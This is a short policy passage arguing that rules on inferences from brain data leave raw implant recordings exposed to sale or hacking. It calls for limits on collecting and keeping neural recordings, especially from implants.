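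A rule about inferences doesn't protect a recording that nobody has analysed yet. A company could store years of raw data from an implant without inferring anything, then sell the data to a buyer, or lose them to hackers, in a country with no such rule. Limits on collecting and keeping brain recordings would reduce that risk, and they are most urgent for implants.
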